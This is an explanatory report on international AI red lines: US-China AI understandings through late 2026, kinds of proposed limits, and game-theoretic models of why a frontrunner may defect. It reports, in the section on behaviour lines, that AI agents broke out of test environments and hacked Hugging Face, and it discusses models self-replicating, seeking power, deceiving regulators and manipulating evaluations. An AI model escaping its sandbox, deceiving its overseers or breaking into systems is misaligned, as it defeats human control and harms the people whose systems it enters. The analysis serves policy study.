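# International agreement on AI red lines and the frontrunner's incentive to defect

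## Red lines, the frontrunner, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

International red lines for artificial intelligence (AI) are limits that states would agree not to cross in building or using AI. Some proposals would forbid a particular use, such as letting software decide to fire nuclear weapons. Others would forbid building systems above a certain level of ability, at least until researchers know how to control them. The idea borrows from arms control and has the same main difficulty, which is that every state would like the others to stop but has its own reasons to carry on. The difficulty is greater when one state is ahead, because the leader gives up the most by stopping. The United States and China are the states whose consent matters most. By early December 2026 their governments had reached several understandings on AI, but none limited what either country may build.

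### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many proposed red lines concern it because a state that had it alone might gain a lead nobody else could contest. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), President Donald Trump complains that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and his administration now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI in general, not specifically about superintelligence.

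Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI, and the calculations those chips perform. A leading model needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and governments can count chips or block their sale far more easily than they can control ideas or code.

A red line is a stated limit on building or using AI that all parties agree to treat as a breach if crossed. A government that announces a limit only for itself has made a policy, which it can drop at any time. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025, asked governments to agree on shared limits by the end of 2026.

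The frontrunner, or leader, is the state whose AI projects are furthest ahead, and the rival is the other main state. A state defects when it breaks or refuses mutual restraint to gain on the other side, whether by signing and cheating or by staying out to race. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of conduct in which no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. If mutual restraint is an equilibrium, it can last even between governments that dislike each other, because neither would gain by breaking it. If it is not, signing an agreement gives them little reason to keep to it.

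### Who is ahead, and by how much

The United States is the frontrunner in late 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, by the security scholar Lonergan (2026), quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated with Chinese officials over AI that September, referring to "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". There is little dispute about the order, but more about the size of the US lead, which depends on what one measures.

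The American lead in models is short. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download trail them by some months. The Chinese company Alibaba claimed in November that its new flagship rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Comparisons of public models can also overstate or understate the gap, because the leading laboratories have stronger systems they have not released.

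The gap in chips looks much longer. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers "are probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export restrictions and did not say how many years. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply. The low orders do not show how good the Chinese alternatives are, since China may be able to do without the H200 or may have decided to accept worse chips for a while.

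Current estimates of the gap range from near parity in models to many years in chips. A rival can hope to close a gap of months in models while diplomats are still negotiating. A gap of years in chips would last longer, and it would let the leader run more and larger systems even if both sides had equally good ideas. Both governments treat the contest as important. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and cites China's latest five-year plan, whose drafters call on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

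### From a nuclear principle to an incident channel

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout quoted by Lonergan. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and neither side signs the other's. The official Chinese summary included the same point.

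The statement has no legal force. It covers a single decision, which neither government had shown any wish to hand to a machine, and it places no limits on what AI laboratories in either country build. Neither side could check the other's compliance, because from outside a missile launched on a general's order looks the same as one launched by a program. The statement also doesn't cover the steps that lead up to a launch decision, so a president could make the final choice personally but base it on a machine's warning. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations and command and control among the military jobs in which AI may bring large advantages, and she argues that building it into the decision-making of two nuclear powers creates new risks of instability.

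In September 2026 the two governments moved from stating a principle to setting up a dialogue on AI. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that involved national security. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That explains why both governments already referred to the "next" exchange when they announced at the end of the visit that they were establishing a dialogue.

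ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House and Chinese State Council texts side by side, and they match almost word for word. Both governments undertook to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the talks an "SI Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while the State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026". The difference in names is trivial but a little odd, because the White House had also announced that the two countries agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government did not use it in its next publication. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the outcome from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "artificial intelligence".

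A more substantive difference was that the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, included statements that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must remain under human control. The White House passage on AI covered only the dialogue and the channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

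The two governments agreed to talk again and to open a channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. But in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The summit also produced a promise to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in these commitments, though analysts valued the new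 working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Some of the disappointment with the September outcome comes from judging it as arms control, when it was meant as a confidence-building measure. Lonergan defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of lowering tension and the risk of accidental escalation. Arms control limits what the parties may build, hold or use, usually through a treaty and usually with some means of checking compliance.

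Nuclear agreements include clear examples of each. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres gave officials somewhere to send notifications but removed no missiles. New START, by contrast, capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It was the last treaty to do so, and its expiry on 5 February 2026 left the world's two largest arsenals uncapped for the first time in over half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

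Lonergan classes the Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures. She writes that they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power, and that they have no enforcement or verification. She does not dismiss them for that. Because the measures require so little, rivals can adopt them while still distrusting each other. The danger they address is real. If an AI agent developed in one country broke into computer networks in the other, the victims could easily mistake an accident for an attack, and a quick message might stop them from retaliating. Bessent gave much the same purpose when he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

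The weakness is that a warning line works only when the sender decides to use it. Silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the government is keeping an incident quiet. The state with the most advanced systems may also have the most to report, and a rival could learn something about how a model works from a frank account of how it failed. A government could comply fully with the September texts and still develop AI as fast as it can.

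### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders would advance the Dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

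Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump then told NBC they had talked about SI and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what the minimum would be. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

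If that account is accurate, the rule is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also looser. Biden and Xi spoke of human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*, which would include someone who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. Bessent was also inconsistent about the rule's scope. In a single sentence, as AsiaOne quotes it, he applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A single drone strike would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second.

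In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's, and it describes what the countries should do, whereas Bessent described something they had already agreed. The two accounts are compatible, but nothing in Xinhua's would contradict a Chinese official who denied any specific military commitment.

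The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a red line than a telephone link is, because it is a rule about conduct. It still lacks most of what would make it a red line: an agreed text, a definition of "major", and any way for one side to inspect the other's chain of command. It also places no limit on development. Bessent presented this as a strength, saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement because the two were unrelated. He is probably right, since the leader can keep the promise without giving up any of its lead.

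The governments planned for the Dialogue to meet by November. Whether it did depends on whether the two presidents' discussion of AI at the Shenzhen summit counts as a meeting. The Korea Times had read the White House's "next exchange" as a reference to the summit itself. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the trip mentions a session of the Dialogue. A separate working session, with the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected, remains unconfirmed.

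In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reported. His position is compatible with a channel and a promise about military decisions, but it leaves very little room for an international body with power over American laboratories.

Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He intends to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Independent checks would go further than anything in the American and Chinese texts. The Compact is still only a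 proposal, and its prospects depend heavily on the United States and China, which have the most AI development to check.

### The question that remains

A state that is behind the leader can also have its own reasons to refuse a limit, if it fears that the limit would keep it behind. On the day of their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and included no plan for the three-way nuclear arms reductions that Trump has long wanted. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected talks on such reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

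With AI, the positions are less settled and the leader's problem comes sooner. The United States would probably reach a red line on development first. It would have to stop there while ahead and trust that China would stop at the same place months or years later. China would have to believe that the United States had really stopped. If it did not, it might look for ways to sabotage American projects, and the fear of that could change how much Washington values signing an agreement. The understandings of 2024 to 2026 did not limit the race itself, so they have not tested whether either government's restraint can last when one side is ahead.

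## What makes a red line one that states can keep

Whether rival states can keep a red line depends heavily on what it forbids. A ban on letting software fire nuclear weapons would not affect the everyday work of AI companies, but a ceiling on the size of AI training runs would constrain it, starting with companies in the leading state. Current proposals would forbid four quite different kinds of thing.

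### Uses, behaviour, capabilities and inputs

A red line on uses bans people from using AI for certain tasks, even ones the system may be able to do well. Besides nuclear launch, examples include social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their conduct, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

A red line on behaviour restricts what the AI system itself does, whatever its user wanted. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors give the example of an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even when this would help it with a legitimate request. They also list breaking into computers and self-replication, in which a system copies itself on its own. Governments mostly police misuse by punishing people afterwards, but for system behaviour they can also require a safer design in advance.

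A red line on capabilities limits what a system could do, as measured in tests, even if it has never done so. A model that could copy itself to another server but never has would breach a red line on that capability, though it would comply with one on the behaviour.

A red line on inputs and activities restricts how developers make a system, before anyone knows what it can do. Examples include a ceiling on training compute and a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human direction.

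### The scientists' list

The best-known list of AI red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements. The signatories at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed.

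IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. No system should act to increase its own power "unduly". No system should give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

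The words "be able to" turn the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception into limits on what a system can do, which are much stricter than a rule against doing these things. The signatories also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. With registration, a government would know where its largest projects are, without forbidding any of them.

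Later meetings dealt with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists wanted developers to show their governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines, and suggested that countries could bar non-compliant developers from their markets, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate verification, according to a summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

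The 2024 red line on cyberattacks was an absolute prohibition. At the London meeting of April 2026, scientists warned that some leading systems can already execute attacks that once took specialists weeks, according to the English text of their statement in Tsinghua University's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It is debatable whether that breaches the 2024 wording, but the scientists no longer wrote as though the ability could be prevented. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to fix those levels in a legal compact.

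### The Global Call and its deadline

The most prominent attempt to get governments to adopt such lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a governance non-profit, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed.

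The organisers give ten examples of red lines, from nuclear command to systems that nobody can switch off, but deliberately endorse none and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. For enforcement they imagine a treaty, national regulators and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even hostile governments want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. That is a fair reason for every state to want a limit, but it doesn't explain why the leading state would accept one that made it give up more than any other state.

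Their timetable was also more modest than their headline demand, as it aimed only to start treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define clearer ones in July. A General Assembly resolution or a group of willing ministers would then open the negotiations.

The next steps were mostly discussions. The organisers held six workshops in five countries in as many months, and reported that the same fields of risk came up at every one. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers one of these workshops, says that the specific lines it lists did not have the full consensus of participants. They had agreed on topics, which is much easier than agreeing on limits. Before the Geneva dialogue in July, organisers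 gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

Support grew in September. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no thresholds, and no American or Chinese leader signed.

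President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that warning and notes that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

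The Call's organisers and the non-profit AI Safety Connect made more specific demands on 24 September, about three months before the Call's deadline. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, to set a common threshold that independent experts verify, and to open negotiations "now". Two months later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives his timescale, which ends well after the Call's deadline. The campaign has helped to put red lines on the diplomatic agenda, but governments will miss the deadline.

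### Four tests of a keepable line

The World Economic Forum paper argues that a red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere, but it acknowledges that several popular candidates fail these criteria. For example, whether a chatbot's answer amounts to help with a weapon depends on what the user intends and already knows. The criteria are sensible for a regulator dealing with companies. Rival governments need more, because no higher authority can settle their disputes and each worries about what the other would gain from a breach.

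Both sides must be able to tell when either has crossed a red line. It isn't enough for a developer to know that its own model has failed a test if the rival government never learns the result.

The breach also has to come before the danger. If a treaty forbids only the catastrophe, the other side finds out too late to do anything. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former Israeli financial regulator, argues that the U.S. and China should agree on warning signs in advance. Wagman suggests watching for rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in compute use. When the signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

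Her proposal deals well with timing, but it is unclear how rapid "rapid growth" must be, so a party could approach the line in small steps, each of them deniable. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this matters in two books on bargaining between adversaries. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was a better place to meet only because each person could expect the other to think of it too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and he thought that limits in war work in much the same way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" leaves room for argument about how much, where and in what circumstances.

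The later book also describes how a commitment without such a natural stopping place erodes. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. No single step seems worth a quarrel, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this salami tactics. A government could test an AI agreement in the same way, and a company that never set out to cheat could erode one by repeatedly finding reasons for one more exception.

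Finally, the line should require the parties to give up comparable amounts. Identical wording does not guarantee this, because a state that could not exceed the limit anyway gives up nothing by accepting it.

The table applies these tests to one line of each kind.

| Line | Can both sides tell? | Does the breach come before the danger? | Does it resist small steps? | Are the costs comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
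| Use: no AI system decides to launch nuclear weapons | No, without a view inside the other's command system | Yes, since a government would hand over the decision before any launch | The final decision does, but the advice leading up to it does not | Yes, and low |
| Behaviour: no system copies itself without permission | The developer often can, the rival seldom | Barely, as the first breach may be the accident | Partly, because broad permissions can empty the rule | Low for both with punishment afterwards, but very high for the leader if it must prove safety first |
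| Capability: no system scores above a set level on a cyberattack test | Only with a shared test and access to unreleased models | Yes, if the level is low enough | No, because scores creep upwards | No, the leader gets there first |
| Input: no training run uses more than a set amount of compute | Better than for the others, because large runs need many chips | Yes, but by a margin that shrinks as methods improve | Partly, because developers can split or relabel runs | No, the leader has more chips to hold back |

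### Where the lines give way

The nuclear line is relatively easy for states to keep because its subject is so unusual. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command, while most AI risk has none of these features. The line is also a natural focal point, because "never a machine" is as simple a rule as "no gas". Violations would be hard to detect, but that matters little when neither government is tempted to cheat.

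It can be hard to tell who has breached a behaviour line, even though such lines look precise. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a UN scientific panel cited by the Center on International Cooperation. If a treaty had forbidden AI systems to break into computers, the United States would have been in breach even though its government had decided nothing. China would then have had to judge whether the breach was an accident, negligence or a weapons test disguised as an accident. A workable treaty would need to set out what a government owes the others after an accident, as well as what it must not do on purpose.

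How demanding a behaviour line is depends on who must prove what. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, would require developers to show before release that a system will stay within the line. The essay argues that self-replication suits this approach better than "power-seeking" because copying is an identifiable act, while a persuasive answer or a request for more compute may be innocent. But it concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot give such proof for any line. If that proof were strictly required, a rule against self-replication would halt the release of nearly every leading model. If regulators instead punished breaches only afterwards, the same rule would demand very little of developers, and enforcement might come too late. Two governments could sign the same text but understand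 it as imposing different obligations.

Capability limits are hard to set because test scores have no obvious cutoff. If the limit is 70, a model that scores 71 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 69, and a laboratory that has just spent heavily on training will dispute the test. The developer may also learn that it has crossed the line only after the model is trained. That makes release an important point for control, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back.

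A compute ceiling also needs a number, though it applies earlier in the process. Precedent can make a number a focal point. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators could start from that figure because it is already in law and everyone knows it. But as developers learn to get more ability out of the same compute, a ceiling that was cautious one year could be dangerously high a few years later, and lowering it would mean renegotiating the agreement.

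A ceiling on the size of training runs would affect countries unequally. If negotiators set it just above the largest American run so far, American companies would have to stop scaling up almost at once, while Chinese companies could keep growing until they reached the same point. The American advantage in chips would no longer allow larger training runs, although it would still let American companies run more copies of their systems. Beijing might object to that remaining advantage, and Washington to most of the ceiling's other effects.

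Recursive self-improvement is perhaps the hardest case. Concern about it exists in both countries. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to *World AI Conference Recap*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety. A limit would restrict a central part of the race, because a state whose AI can speed up its own research may turn a small lead into a large one. This line is also the most exposed to salami tactics. An AI system might suggest some code, then write all of it, then choose which experiments to run, until a human is approving a month of its plans in one afternoon. It would be hard to say at which step human direction ended. The Beijing statement required human "assistance" as well as approval, which is better than approval alone, but it did not specify how much assistance was enough.

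### Easy lines and costly ones

The red lines that states accept most easily, such as the nuclear promise and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, tend to restrain the frontrunner least. A ceiling on compute or a limit on self-improvement would restrain it much more, but these lines are vaguely defined, their thresholds are open to dispute, and states have the most to gain from cheating on them. The difficulty of defining them is partly technical, but governments also have less reason to agree on a clear definition when it would limit what they can do.

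Red lines on uses of AI are not always easy to agree on, either. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 163 to 5 on autonomous weapons, yet a conference in Geneva the same month ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Legal AF (2026), in *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*. Armed forces want these weapons, whereas hardly any general wants a machine to start a nuclear war. What a red line would take away from the strongest parties probably predicts whether it succeeds better than whether it restricts a use or an input.

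Supporters of modest lines reply that stricter ones have to begin with modest ones. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* predicts that an agreement on limits will provide a basis for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. Officials who have worked out one definition together will find the next one less difficult, and a government that has kept an easy promise has at least some record to point to. The American and Chinese understandings since 2024 give this reply some support because the talks have widened, but they are weaker evidence of movement towards limits on development.

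The reply is more convincing for some modest lines than for others. The nuclear promise required no shared test or exchange of data, so the two sides learn almost nothing from keeping it about how to check an AI system. They would learn more from the tripwire that the scientists proposed in London. Washington and Beijing would each need people able to measure cyber capability, and under a joint agreement they would have to agree on a threshold and tell each other when a model reached it. A model that reached the threshold would be delayed, not necessarily permanently, so the leader would give up much less than under a ban. Even so, the first models delayed would probably be American.

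## When mutual restraint holds without an enforcer

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement on AI, so it will last only if each expects to do worse by breaking it. Economists and philosophers have worked out when this could be true in a race to superintelligence. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous the race is and how much the winner gains.

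### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states each choose between racing and pausing, and let u(x, y) be what a state gets when it chooses x and the other chooses y. Mutual restraint is a cooperative equilibrium if u(pause, pause) is at least as large as u(race, pause) for both states. Mutual racing may also be an equilibrium, in which case either pattern could last once the states settled into it.

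In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out two such games. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) Their first table shows the situation as advocates of racing see it. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
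| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had paused.

Their final table shows how they think the payoffs really stand.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
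| A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the story, hunters can catch a deer only if all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave to catch a hare. A now does best by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria.

The two games need different remedies. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or a long relationship in which a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. In a trust game, each state already does better by pausing if the other pauses, and the states lack only confidence in each other. With the payoffs in the second table, A should pause if it thinks there is more than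 a one-in-three chance that B will.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also model the race as a trust game, with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for pausing alone. With these payoffs, the probability A must assign to the other side's restraint before pausing falls to one in nine. They conclude that even far from perfect inspection could support an agreement.

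That conclusion depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If racing alone were worth 4.9 in the second table instead of 3, the game would still be a trust game, but A would need to be about 91 percent sure that B would show restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their figures beyond the ranking. The ranking is enough to show that A doesn't need to be certain of B, but not how confident A needs to be.

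They change three payoffs in the first table to produce the second. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race would raise several catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the first state to build AGI might not gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist that state. It might need to be many steps ahead to gain one, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation.

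The game changes only if racing *alone* becomes less attractive than mutual restraint. Danger can make it so, but only if the lone racer expects to suffer from it too. Making mutual racing worse is not enough. If its payoff in the first table drops to 1 and nothing else changes, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and both states are worse off when they race.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the same two games to relations between states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them may end up less secure than before, even if none wanted to attack. Jervis thought that states would cooperate more readily if they gained more from mutual restraint and less from cheating, and if each had better grounds to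 expect restraint from the other. He also thought it would help to reduce the harm a state suffers when the other side cheats, because a state that can survive being cheated can take the risk of cooperating.

Jervis considered the security dilemma most severe when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look the same. AI may come close to this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments cannot count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may judge the balance of power very differently. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers, for example by finding the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such efforts. Even if he is right, a government that fears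 a first strike may act on that fear.

In a trust game, a mistaken belief can be enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which does not fit a consistent policy of racing. It tightened those controls again in November, though. If American officials wrongly concluded that China was racing and sped up in response, they would give China a reason to start. However, the lack of public signs is fairly weak evidence that China is not racing, since a government racing in secret would try to hide it.

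### Four outcomes from four variables

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game need not be an assumption. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive it from a model in which a frontrunner and a rival each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, which combines computing power, research progress and national wealth.
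- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 it makes no difference who wins safely, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead is worth. When σ is low, even a small lead makes victory very likely. When it is high, the contest is closer to a coin toss.

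In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and a state that wins while pausing has none. They take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But those surveys were about advanced AI in general, and the model uses the figure as the risk added by racing instead of pausing. If careful development also carried some risk, racing would add less than 15 percentage points.

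When both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Each state then pauses only if C reaches a certain threshold, which depends on what its opponent does:

- If the opponent pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- If the opponent races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost that racing gives. The term q is the *opponent's* chance of winning when both choose the same policy. It appears in both formulas because a state that would probably win anyway has little to gain from racing.

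The table gives the thresholds for a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than racing can make up, since racing adds 0.15 on the same scale.

| State | Pauses beside a pausing opponent if C is at least | Pauses against a racing opponent if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no lead | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Frontrunner, lead of 0.2 | 0 | 1.35 |
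| Rival, lead of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

In a level race, a C of 3 lies between the two thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86, so each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this "trust", and it is the trust game described above. If C is below 1.59, which they call "preemption", each state would race even if the other paused, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome. If C is above 8.86, each state would pause whatever the other did, which they call "safe harmony".

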